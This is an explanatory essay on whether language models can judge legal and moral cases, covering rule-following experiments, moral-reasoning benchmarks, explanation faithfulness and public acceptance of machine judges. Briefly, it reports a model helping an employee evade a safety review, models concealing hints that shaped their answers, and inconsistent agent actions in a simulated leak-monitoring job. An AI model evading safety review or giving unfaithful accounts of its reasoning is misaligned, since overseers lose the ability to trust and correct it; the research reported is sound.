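However, many of the judges in South Dakota made a plain mistake rather than exercising discretion. Rodgers moved away after the accident, but the legal test is where people lived when it happened. Of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer, 14 wrote that the parties lived in different states. When Posner and Saran tried GPT-4o on this case, it made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. They found GPT-5's explanations accurate throughout.

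Posner and Saran suspect that what they call "cap aversion" also influenced the judges. The file describes Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and the judges may have wanted her to receive full compensation. Of the 28 judges for whom the law pointed to the Kansas cap, only nine applied it.

The mistake about where people lived partly fits this theory. Nine of the 23 judges made it when it brought Parker an extra $500,000, compared with five of the 25 for whom it cost her that much. Confusion alone should have made the mistake about equally common in both groups, and if it had been only a pretext for helping her, nobody in the second group should have made it. Confusion and a wish to help Parker probably both played a part, but with so few judges the difference could also be due to chance.

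GPT-5 might have scored well because the original study was in its training data. Posner and Saran tested this by giving it the files and asking where they came from. It could not identify the source, and several times it confidently attributed the files to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They also told GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment, and it still followed the law every time.

Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, but the other models followed the law less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o followed it about 90% of the time, OpenAI's o4-mini 79%, and Llama 4 Maverick 75%, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 did so in only half the cases. The newest models in the test were the strictest, and Posner and Saran expect this trend to continue. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and two cases are not enough to establish how their successors would judge. Posner and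 Saran also cite a paper by Jonathan Choi, due out in 2027, which found that off-the-shelf models disagree a lot with one another about legal questions and are very sensitive to their wording.

### Did the models judge better or worse than the judges?

A formalist will say that GPT-4o judged better than the human judges. Horvat and Vuković gave the same help to the same kind of army, so the law should treat them alike, and GPT-4o came much closer to doing so. Posner and Saran write that many of their readers have drawn this conclusion.

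In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues examined bail decisions in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. They built a statistical model that predicted this risk from facts such as the defendant's criminal record, and estimated that following it could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many also considered the seriousness of the charge and public safety, which the statute excluded.

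Posner and Saran read the same facts differently. They suggest that judges who partly subvert a statute may be doing something normal and useful, because they adapt it to real disputes and avoid results that the public would find absurd. This is sometimes true, as when the court in *Riggs v. Palmer* refused to let a murderer inherit. But the bail study is a poor example of useful flexibility, since the judges probably kept people in jail who would have turned up for trial. The study is also a poor guide to cases like Horvat's, because nobody can check afterwards whether he deserved to go free.

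Posner and Saran concede that "we may not be able to know" whether GPT-4o or the judges decided better. But they think the model decided like a law student, and that this clue counts "decisively" against it. In April, Posner asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

Most people would not want students as judges, but that is weak evidence that a model which decides cases like a student would judge badly. Learner drivers signal at every turn, even on empty roads, while many experienced drivers don't bother. Learners are worse drivers because they misjudge speeds and gaps, not because they signal. A self-driving car that always signalled would resemble learners, but not in a way that makes them worse drivers. Similarly, students may be unfit to judge because they can't manage a trial or tell when a witness is lying, and the war-crimes experiment tested neither skill.

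Some people have regarded the law student's approach as the ideal. In *Is Justice Blind?* (1952), J. Warren Madden wrote that the blindfolded statue of justice suggests a court that decides cases as a law student does in an examination, ignoring whether the parties are "charming or repellant".

The models resembled the students only in part. GPT-4o never mentioned policy, which the students mentioned more than anyone else did, and Gemini 3 Pro followed the precedent far more rigidly than the students did. No students took part in the car-accident experiment, so the argument doesn't apply to GPT-5's perfect score.

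A better argument for the judges would be that experience had taught them when to depart from the law. If it had, they would have done so mainly where following the law would have been unjust. The seven-country study gives some reason to doubt this. When Spamann and colleagues explained the sentencing task, they used an example sentence of 10, 25 or 40 years, chosen at random. That number appeared to influence the judges more than the precedent did. Being swayed by an arbitrary number is not wisdom, so departing from the law is not in itself a sign of good judgement.

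The judges' leniency towards Horvat is also hard to defend on moral grounds. His regret might be a reason to shorten his sentence, but it does nothing for the civilians his shipments helped to kill. It is a strange reason to find him not guilty when a less likeable man who did the same things would go to prison.

They have a much stronger case on Parker. Posner and Saran point out that full compensation for injured people is a moral principle that applies whether or not the victim is likeable. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down damage caps of this kind. Kansas's supreme court did so in 2019, soon after the judges took part in the experiment, though it relied on the right to a jury trial and not on the cap's unfairness. GPT-5 would have applied the cap every time, but a judge who found a lawful way around it in 2017 might reasonably feel vindicated by the Kansas ruling.

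But ten of the 61 judges capped Parker's damages when the expected answer was to award her the full amount. Five of them did so after wrongly counting Rodgers's later move, and preferring GPT-5's answer to theirs doesn't require a theory of justice.

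## Can a model's moral reasoning be tested directly?

The verdicts alone could not show whether GPT-4o or the human judges had handled Horvat's appeal better. Philosophy examiners face a similar problem with essays on euthanasia, so they mark the argument instead of the conclusion. Researchers have begun to assess language models in the same way. If the method works, people who disagree about who should win a case could still agree on whether a model had reasoned well about it.

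### From copying verdicts to giving reasons

Delphi was a prominent early attempt to give a machine moral judgement. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on people's judgements about everyday situations, so that it would approve of helping a friend but not of helping a friend spread fake news. They acknowledged that Delphi was inconsistent and prone to bias.

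Talat, Blix, Valvoda and colleagues argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that the whole approach was mistaken. Delphi's developers had presented it as a description of what people think, but judging new situations amounts to telling people what they ought to do. An average of opinions is a poor basis for that, because moral views develop through argument and dissent, which averaging removes. Delphi's answers also mixed different meanings of "bad". For example, it labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, which is medical advice rather than a moral judgement.

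Some of this criticism is now dated. Delphi gave short answers to short descriptions, whereas a current model can read a long case file and defend its conclusion at length. Developers also no longer need a special collection of moral verdicts. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, note that training on general internet text, and then on instructions and human feedback, was enough to produce some moral reasoning. But text and feedback also over-represent some people's opinions, and a model that decided cases would tell people what to do far more forcefully than Delphi did.

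Matching people's verdicts is weak evidence of moral skill. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out that a program that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. They cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues in which models got "superhuman" scores on sets of ethical questions but changed their verdicts when the researchers reworded a question without altering its moral content.

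### Telling competence from imitation

In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for better tests. They distinguish moral performance, giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, the ability to reach them for morally relevant reasons. UAB Reporter (2026), published by the university where one of the researchers teaches, describes the obstacles they see to testing for competence.

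The roadmap calls one of these the *facsimile problem*: a model may imitate moral reasoning without being able to do it. Models have read the standard moral dilemmas along with decades of commentary on them, so a good answer may come from memory rather than reasoning. The roadmap recommends testing models on new cases that they cannot have seen, including some designed to trick a model that is guessing what the examiner wants to hear.

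Moral choices also involve many considerations at once, and some details matter only in combination with others. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. A tester can therefore change one detail at a time and check that the answer changes only when it should. In the cyclist's case, a competent model's decision might change if the van had been doing 15 miles an hour, but not if it had been blue.

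The remaining obstacle is that a model can argue from incompatible moral standpoints. It may defend a choice when asked to reason as a utilitarian and condemn the same choice when asked to reason as a Kantian. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) consider this the most serious of the three problems. This ability would be useful in an advocate, but the parties to a case need to know which standpoint will decide it. Moral norms also differ between cultures, and the roadmap acknowledges that no test can remove that difficulty.

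### Marking the reasoning

Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five skills and tested each separately. Six language models and some members of the public answered questions about 12 short ethical stories from published research. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each skill. The researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each story, so the models' answers were compared with those of fairly careful people.

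The models did well, but the stories had made the task easy. Whoever writes a moral dilemma usually leaves out the weather and the furniture, and uses words such as "steal" that show the reader what is at stake. For a second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new stories without morally loaded language and with the important details buried among irrelevant ones. The table shows how many of the six models did significantly better or worse than the public:

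| Skill | Published stories | New, cluttered stories |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the morally relevant details | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighing their importance | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Explaining why they matter | 1 better | no difference |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | 1 better | no difference |
| Noticing what information is missing | 4 better | 1 better |

The differences were modest. The researchers estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat the public's answer at spotting relevant details about 53% of the time on the published stories and 41% on the cluttered ones. Developers have since replaced all six models. But a court file is much more like a cluttered story than a tidy one, so a legal model would most need to show that it can spot the relevant details among irrelevant ones.

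*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas that relies on 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to set the standard for a good analysis. For each dilemma, one expert wrote a *rubric*, a list of at least 20 points that a good analysis should include or avoid, and weighted each point from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the list. Another language model then checked each answer against the rubric, which made it practical to cover all 23,018 points.

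This method can reward good reasoning whatever conclusion it reaches. For 30 of the dilemmas, the researchers had experts write high-quality analyses defending opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. If this result holds in a larger sample, a marker can judge the quality of an argument separately from its conclusion, at least in dilemmas with two defensible answers.

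The models' reasoning satisfied 81% of the points about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. Skill in mathematics or coding did not predict a model's score. Small models often scored higher than larger ones from the same developer, perhaps because the small models wrote out more of their reasoning and so mentioned more of the points on the list.

Zhu and Lazar think MoReBench made the models look worse than they are. (Lazar also co-authored the study with the cluttered stories.) They asked models to write the rubrics themselves, as the experts had. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, rubrics by three leading models captured 84–89% of the content of the experts' rubrics, although the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68–72%. The models' rubrics also contained many points the experts had missed.

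Zhu and Lazar then looked for faults in the experts' rubrics. MoReBench's instructions required each point to be something most good answers would include, and Zhu and Lazar judged that 44% of the points were too specific. Rewriting such a point might turn a requirement to recommend a written apology into a requirement to consider how to repair the friendship. After the rewriting, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify and weigh moral considerations at least as well as experts.

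The original rubrics were probably too strict, since even the experts' best analyses scored little more than half marks. It is less clear that the new scores show expert-level reasoning. GPT-5.4 rewrote the rubrics, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked them and a third model marked the answers, so language models set much of the standard they then met. The revised test also hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2.

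The rubric-writing results have a similar weakness. Llama 3.2 3B, another very small model, captured 81% of the experts' content. This suggests that any model trained on enough text can easily list the considerations people usually raise, as we would expect given the facsimile problem. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that moral reasoning is more than listing as many considerations as possible. Of the 5,748 points they counted as unique to the models, 2,559 concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way, and they accept that some of these may not be moral considerations.

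The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they set different tasks. Models seem to know which considerations matter when given a tidy dilemma. They do less well at combining those considerations in an answer, though how much less depends on how strictly the answer is marked. The evidence that they struggle to find what matters in a messy story comes from older models, and today's may be better. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* takes the optimistic view that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

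### Who writes the rubric?

Somebody has to choose who marks the reasoning, even though marking it was meant to avoid the dispute over verdicts. Suppose two experts write rubrics for a case about where a child should live. One gives three points for considering the child's wishes and one for the stability of her schooling, and the other does the reverse. An answer that discusses only the child's wishes scores 75% with the first expert and 25% with the second. As with the weights given to litigants and politicians, the choice of expert could determine which of two models scores higher.

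MoReBench's experts were 74% men, and 83% came from the United States, Britain or Canada. A second reviewer can catch one person's oversights but not assumptions the whole group shares. Religious scholars or family-court judges would probably have written somewhat different rubrics.

Kilov and colleagues used members of the public as markers, which raises two problems. Professional philosophers' answers scored no better than the public's, so either philosophical training doesn't help with such stories or people without it don't notice the difference it makes. The markers also did not agree very closely. On average, about 73% of them chose the more popular answer in each comparison, but random choices would have given a little over 60%, because in a small group one answer usually gets more votes by luck.

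A tester could instead compare models with the whole range of human opinion. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgements by other users. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, then compared the percentage of human and model judgements that found the behaviour acceptable. If 50% of people accepted it and the model always did, the gap was 50 percentage points.

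Models' judgements were close to people's on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. Where people divided almost evenly, the average gap was about 34 points for OpenAI's models, which often kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable". The models also justified their verdicts with a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people, and autonomy alone made up 22.3%, compared with 5.5% for people.

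It isn't obvious that a legal model should close this gap. A judge usually has to decide for one side even if the public is evenly split, and the opinions of Reddit users are not a standard of justice. But a model that gives the same confident answer every time may not detect that a case is controversial. If every court used it, the same side of a real moral disagreement would lose in all of them.

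Researchers can test whether a model's judgements are consistent without choosing anyone to mark them. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act of cruelty. A model that rates A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A cannot be ranking them by how wrong they are. The models' answers fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets of choices, but fitted it firmly in only eight. Swapping the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

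When the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five appeared to have a clear ranking much like most people's. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the sets of choices that went into it. An evaluation that reports only averages could therefore make a model appear to have settled values when it doesn't.

These models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them look less consistent than they can be. People's moral choices also change with the order of the options. But Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found similar inconsistency in more realistic settings. They gave nine leading models three simulated jobs, including monitoring an industrial plant with a developing chemical leak and instructions to wait for legal review. In the most extreme case, rewording the situation changed how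 often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently in all three jobs.

Consistency is not enough for moral competence, since a model that always favoured the richer party would be consistent. But a model whose decision depends on the wording of the file is not deciding for morally relevant reasons, however good its written opinion is.

### Do the stated reasons explain the decision?

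Suppose a model rules against the van driver because he was rude in court, then writes an excellent opinion about wet roads and fading light. A marker with a rubric would give the opinion a high score. An appeal court would probably uphold the ruling, since appeal judges can only check the written reasons. Nobody could tell from the opinion that the driver had lost for a bad reason.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation *faithful* if it identifies all the important causes of the decision and correctly describes how they led to it. An unfaithful explanation can still be logically flawless. Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a note saying, for example, that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the note probably influenced it, so the researchers check whether its written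 reasoning mentions the note.

A model's explanation usually leaves out some of what influenced its answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint and found that models disclosed using them in well under 20% of cases. Training that rewarded correct answers made the explanations more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

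*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports other researchers' finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, as it might in a long calculation. This may offer little reassurance in moral cases, because the models that Wasson and colleagues tested chose the worse of two wrongs before writing any reasons. A model can evidently reach a moral verdict first and justify it afterwards.

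Models' moral language may also be a poor guide to what they will do. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that nearly all explanations from 13 models sounded like the highest stages of a well-known scale of moral development, regardless of the model's size or the instructions it received. Some models gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that models picked up the style of mature moral reasoning in training, though it acknowledges that the evidence for this cause is only correlational.

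Looking inside the model does not yet solve the problem. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigated thousands of unexpected behaviours by editing the model's instructions and seeing what changed. In one case, a model had helped an employee evade a safety review because a line in its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". The researchers then gave another AI system three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions of which edits would change the model's behaviour. Training models to predict the effects of such edits on their own behaviour worked better.

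Human judges do not always explain their decisions faithfully. No judge who decided Horvat's appeal mentioned sympathy for him, although it had apparently swayed several of them. They were not necessarily lying, since people can be unaware of what influences their choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

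It would therefore be unfair to reject a legal model only because its opinions may not reveal what influenced its decisions. Hidden influences are easier to find in a model than in a judge. Someone who suspects that the driver lost because he was rude can give the model the same file a hundred times, changed only to make him polite, and see whether he wins more often. This is a better test for hidden influences than assessing the written opinion. A judge cannot forget a case and decide it afresh, so experiments on judges can reveal a bias in a group but rarely in a particular decision.

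### What a court case adds

Kilov and colleagues left out legal and institutional questions to avoid confusing them with moral ones. Judges must deal with both at once. Fuller's Justice Keen would have pardoned the cave explorers, but thought a judge had no authority to spare them. A model could earn full marks for explaining why Kansas's cap on damages is unfair to Parker without understanding when a judge may refuse to apply the cap. A model that always did what it thought best would be a dangerous judge even if its moral reasoning were excellent.

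These tests also give the model a single, undisputed account of each dilemma, sometimes from a person with a stake in it. In court, opposing lawyers give competing accounts. This may help a model that is bad at finding the important details, because each lawyer will point out the ones that favour their client. But each will also play down the rest, and lawyers could easily exploit a model that changes its verdict when someone rewords the facts. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) comes closer to a courtroom by examining whether a model's reasons withstand scrutiny, though a losing party would have much more at stake when attacking them.

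Real parties can also lie, change their minds or produce a new witness. A model gets credit in a test for identifying missing information. In a dispute over where a child should live, getting that information may mean another hearing and three more months of uncertainty for her, and the judge has to decide whether it is worth the wait.

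## Do people accept moral decisions from a machine, and what does acceptance show?

Even a legal model that reasoned well about morality could fail as a judge if people refused to accept its decisions. Courts rely on most losing parties to pay what they owe, or hand over a child, without police involvement. In *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System*, Simmons noted that critics had examined the bias of predictive algorithms but not whether people would accept them as legitimate. Researchers have since tested this, mostly with *vignettes*, short accounts of imaginary cases that participants read and rate.

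### John Smith's day in court

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) told 1,710 Americans about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In one story, he asks for a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens and is refused. In another, he is denied bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he robs a bank and waves a gun at a teller in poor health, who dies of a heart attack, and he gets the maximum sentence of 15 years for manslaughter.

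Each participant read one story, in which either a human or an algorithm made the decision. The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing and whether the decision was *interpretable*, meaning that anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. At the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants then rated how fair the procedure was, from 1 to 7.

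The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing raised the rating by about 0.3 points, and so did an interpretable decision. When the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people, the gap was 0.58 points and the two improvements were again worth about 0.3 each. These are the average ratings from that second experiment, calculated from the published regression results:

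| | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 |

So people saw some value in a hearing before a machine. But hearings raised the human judge's score at least as much, and the gap between human and algorithm was no smaller when both held hearings than when neither did. What Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting" works only if the algorithm offers something the human doesn't. An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision scored about as well as a human judge who did neither. That could matter in a court too busy to hear people, but it wouldn't make the algorithm the equal of a human judge who does both.

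The researchers also asked what participants thought of the decision-maker. They estimate that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he could put his case for only 2%. The accuracy result is surprising because the stories had described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate. Voters also worry about mistakes. Law360's *Judges On AI* reports a 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 51% chose the statement that AI would hurt state courts by increasing the risk of mistakes.

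The percentages depend on an assumption that the researchers admit is strong and that nobody can verify. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may call it both inaccurate and unfair, without the first opinion causing the second. But if the estimates are roughly right, the gap should shrink as people come to see machines as accurate. Chen and colleagues expect this especially for decisions with a right answer that can be checked. A bail decision partly has such an answer but a 15-year sentence doesn't, so better accuracy figures would do least to reassure people about the moral part of a judge's work.

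These experiments don't show clearly whether people object more to a machine when the decision is a moral one. The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, the only decision that required weighing blame. The differences between these gaps could be due to chance. The larger experiment might have resolved the question, but the researchers used only the bail story, partly because it depends less on moral evaluation.

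The type of case mattered more than the type of judge. Participants gave an average rating of 4.4 to an algorithm that sent John to prison for 15 years, and 3.6 to a human arbitrator who refused him a refund. The researchers suggest this may be because people distrust private arbitration.

### A brief look by a human

All three researchers studied the problem again in a larger team. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants and added a hybrid court, in which a human judge consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. The judge's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others.

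People again rated the algorithm on its own as less fair than a human judge. They rated the hybrid court as fair as the human judge, even when the human in it hardly scrutinised the algorithm's recommendation. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found much the same in a separate experiment, but with only 264 participants they could have missed a modest difference between hybrid and human courts.

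The larger team warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes people comfortable with an algorithm that decides badly. A court that cared only about public approval would have little reason to pay for a thorough review if a brief one won as much approval.

Human review removed the whole gap among White and conservative participants but only part of it among Black liberals.

### Differences between people

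*Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) surveyed 1,800 Americans, split equally between Black, Hispanic and White participants. Participants read about a judge making a bail or sentencing decision and rated the judge's legitimacy and fairness from 1 to 5. They also picked words from a list to describe the judge, and their score was the number of positive words, such as "honesty", minus the number of negative ones, such as "biased".

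| How the judge decides | Legitimacy | Fairness | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own expertise | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.2 |
| Expertise and an AI tool | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.6 |
| AI tool alone | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.4 |

Here even a judge who only consulted AI was rated slightly lower, unlike the judges in the hybrid courts. The ratings may have moved so little because most of the questions behind them were about judges in general, and one story about one judge is unlikely to change someone's opinion of the whole profession. The word scores, which concerned the judge in the story, fell much further. They fell more for sentencing than for bail, which suggests that people do mind AI more when the decision involves blame.

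Fine and colleagues' conclusion that Black participants were more open to AI in court is stronger than their results support. Black participants gave judges slightly higher ratings overall, but the effect of AI on a judge's legitimacy did not differ significantly between the three groups. Participants who thought judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves. A clearer difference was that this correlation was stronger among Black participants than among White ones, but it doesn't show that a judge's endorsement would persuade anyone to trust AI.

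Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025) also describes an early analysis of about 4,800 observations from the hybrid-court experiments, in which the gap between human and robot courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Perhaps people with less confidence in human judges object less when a machine replaces one, and are less reassured when a human approves the machine's work. That would fit the smaller gap and the partial effect among Black liberals, but it fits less well with the higher ratings that Black participants gave judges in Fine and colleagues' study.

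### Differences between disputes

*Algorithms in the court* notes that studies of algorithms outside the courts have reached mixed results, and that in some of them people's sense of fairness depended on the task. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* (Fujita and Watamura, 2026) tested this by asking 1,384 people in Japan whether AI or a human should decide each of 46 kinds of legal dispute. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 4 (definitely human), so an average below 2.5 would mean that people leaned towards AI.

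| Dispute | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Two motorists run a red light and crash | 2.46 |
| An online scam | 2.48 |
| Misuse of another company's patent or trademark | 2.52 |
| A company discriminates against women in jobs and pay | 2.74 |
| Divorcing parents dispute custody | 3.00 |
| Murder | 3.02 |
| Violence towards one's own child | 3.03 |
| A couple files for divorce | 3.06 |

Only the first two of the 46 disputes fell below 2.5. The answers formed two clusters. One, averaging 2.65, contained mostly rule-based disputes involving companies and regulations. The other, averaging 2.89, contained mostly intimate or violent disputes. People who wanted a human for one cluster usually wanted a human for the other. In a second study of 596 people, expectations of AI predicted answers better than anything else the researchers measured.

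The clusters do not separate moral questions from technical ones. Sex discrimination and human-rights violations by a local council both fell into the rule-based cluster, although both raise serious moral questions. People seem most reluctant to use AI when a dispute is personal. A court that automated the cases the public minded least might therefore hand many moral decisions to AI without much protest.

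Two other Japanese experiments suggest that people don't always favour a human, even in an emotional case. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked about 1,700 people in each experiment to act as jurors in a murder case. In the first, a woman had strangled her husband in his sleep. Some participants read that he had regularly beaten her, and others that he was chronically ill and she was fed up with him. In the second, a man had killed his mother, who had terminal cancer.

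In every version, an experienced judge and an AI disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. The researchers expected jurors to side with the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, because those call for human understanding. Jurors were more lenient towards defendants with mitigating circumstances, but they gave the judge's opinion no more weight than the AI's. This could mean that they respected both opinions equally, or ignored both and decided for themselves. The experiment had no group that decided without advice, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Even if jurors did respect the AI's advice, they might not accept letting it pass sentence.

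### Moral authority

People can think a court treated someone fairly without letting its ruling change their own view of right and wrong. In *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority*, Avery (2025) examines the law's influence on people's moral views, which he calls its "halo". People tend to treat what the law requires as morally right, adjust their own beliefs to it, and take it as a sign of what others believe. Avery ran a survey, an experiment on court rulings and another on statutes. The more a court or legislature used AI, the less moral authority people gave its rulings or statutes.

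A brief human review may restore a hybrid court's fairness rating but still leave its rulings with less moral weight than a human court's. Nobody has yet measured both in the same experiment.

Avery sees a threat to the law's role as a pillar of society. He may be right that something would be lost, since *Brown v. Board of Education* might have changed fewer minds about segregation if people had thought a program wrote it. But courts also give authority to unjust rulings, and *Plessy v. Ferguson* might have done less harm if people had been slower to treat it as a moral lesson. If people deferred less to courts on moral questions, that would be a clear loss only if court rulings are mostly better than the opinions people would otherwise hold.

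### Fifteen years from either judge

John received the same 15-year sentence in every version of the bank robbery, but people thought the process less fair when an algorithm imposed it. Chen and colleagues kept the sentence fixed on purpose because they were studying views of the procedure. Whether 15 years was too harsh doesn't depend on who imposed it, so the ratings don't measure whether the sentence was just. They also aren't evidence of how justly a machine would sentence people, whether they are high or low.

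Suppose a model passes 100 sentences, of which 20 are unjust. A judge spends two minutes on each and corrects one of the 20. If the public reacts as the participants in the hybrid-court experiments did, the court's fairness rating will rise to the level of a human court, although 19 people are still serving unjust sentences. A careful judge who corrected 15 of the 20 would earn the court much the same rating. (How much human review improves decisions in practice is a separate question.)

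Hearings and explanations can mislead in the same way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a court could hold long hearings that never affect the result, or give soothing explanations that are untrue. Watamura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people trusted a robot judge as much as a human one if it showed empathy for the defendant. A developer could add sympathetic lines to every judgment without changing any result.

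Public reaction can still reveal faults. If tenants who lose cases decided by a model complain that it ignores photographs of damp, someone can check whether it does, whereas an average fairness rating of 4.3 doesn't identify any specific fault to check. People's reasons for rejecting a decision are therefore better evidence about its quality than the number who reject it.

### Acceptance as part of legitimacy

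Some would object that this treats a court only as a way to produce right answers, when it also has to settle disputes between people who will never agree on the answer. The loser needs a reason to comply even if they think the ruling is wrong, and accepting the procedure can give them one. On this view, acceptance is part of what gives a court its authority.

Chen and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler showing that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. If machine judges weakened that belief, a government might save money on judges and spend it on enforcement. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* connects the issue to the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. It argues that AI judges could damage people's sense of procedural justice, even though AI promises more accurate and consistent decisions.

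Lon Fuller, who invented the case of the cave explorers, thought the distinctive feature of adjudication is that people take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron similarly argues that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. On both views, a hearing has value beyond any improvement in the result.

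On this view, human-washing also seems less deceptive. The story told participants that the review was brief, and they still approved of it. They may have wanted a person to hold the final authority and answer for the decision, which a hurried judge can do as well as a careful one. Or they may not have considered how little a judge would notice in a few minutes. Researchers could test this by telling participants how often the judge overrules the algorithm. If ratings fell sharply when participants learned that the judge almost never does, the original approval would have rested on a misunderstanding.

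Acceptance alone does not make a court legitimate. Many white Southerners accepted the courts that upheld segregation, but this did not give those courts rightful authority over the Black families whose claims the courts dismissed. The result for Black liberals is a much milder example of the same problem. A court's average rating can recover while one group remains unconvinced, and whether the public has then accepted the court depends on whose approval counts.

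The two positions are compatible. A court that nobody accepts will probably fail even if its rulings are just, so acceptance is a reasonable condition to set before installing a legal model. But a court can be accepted and still treat people unjustly.

### Litigants with something to lose

Participants rated John Smith's treatment after reading a few paragraphs about him, and none of them faced prison themselves. The researchers did not measure whether anyone would obey a ruling. About a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether John had been given a hearing, which a real defendant would be unlikely to forget, so the experiments may understate how much a hearing matters. Because John lost every time, the experiments also can't show whether winners mind being judged by an algorithm.

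Chen and colleagues collected their first results in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. People who now ask one for advice every day may find a machine judge less strange, or may trust it less because they have seen chatbots give too many wrong answers in a confident tone. Opinions could also change quickly after one notorious ruling. Results from the United States and Japan may not apply elsewhere.

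When people have something at stake, their preferences may depend on what they expect to get. In a laboratory game, four players in each group of five each had 200 points, worth about €7, which they could put into a shared project. Players who didn't contribute all their points faced a penalty, and could choose whether the computer or the fifth player imposed it. In one version, there were two possible penalties, so a player who had contributed half might lose either 95 or 150 points. The computer picked one at random, while the fifth player was free to choose.

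Players who had held back a lot preferred the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be. They may have expected a human to be angrier with them, though the game doesn't establish their motive. Players generally rated human and computer penalties as equally fair, but they considered the milder penalty fairer when a human had decided to be lenient than when the computer had picked it by chance.

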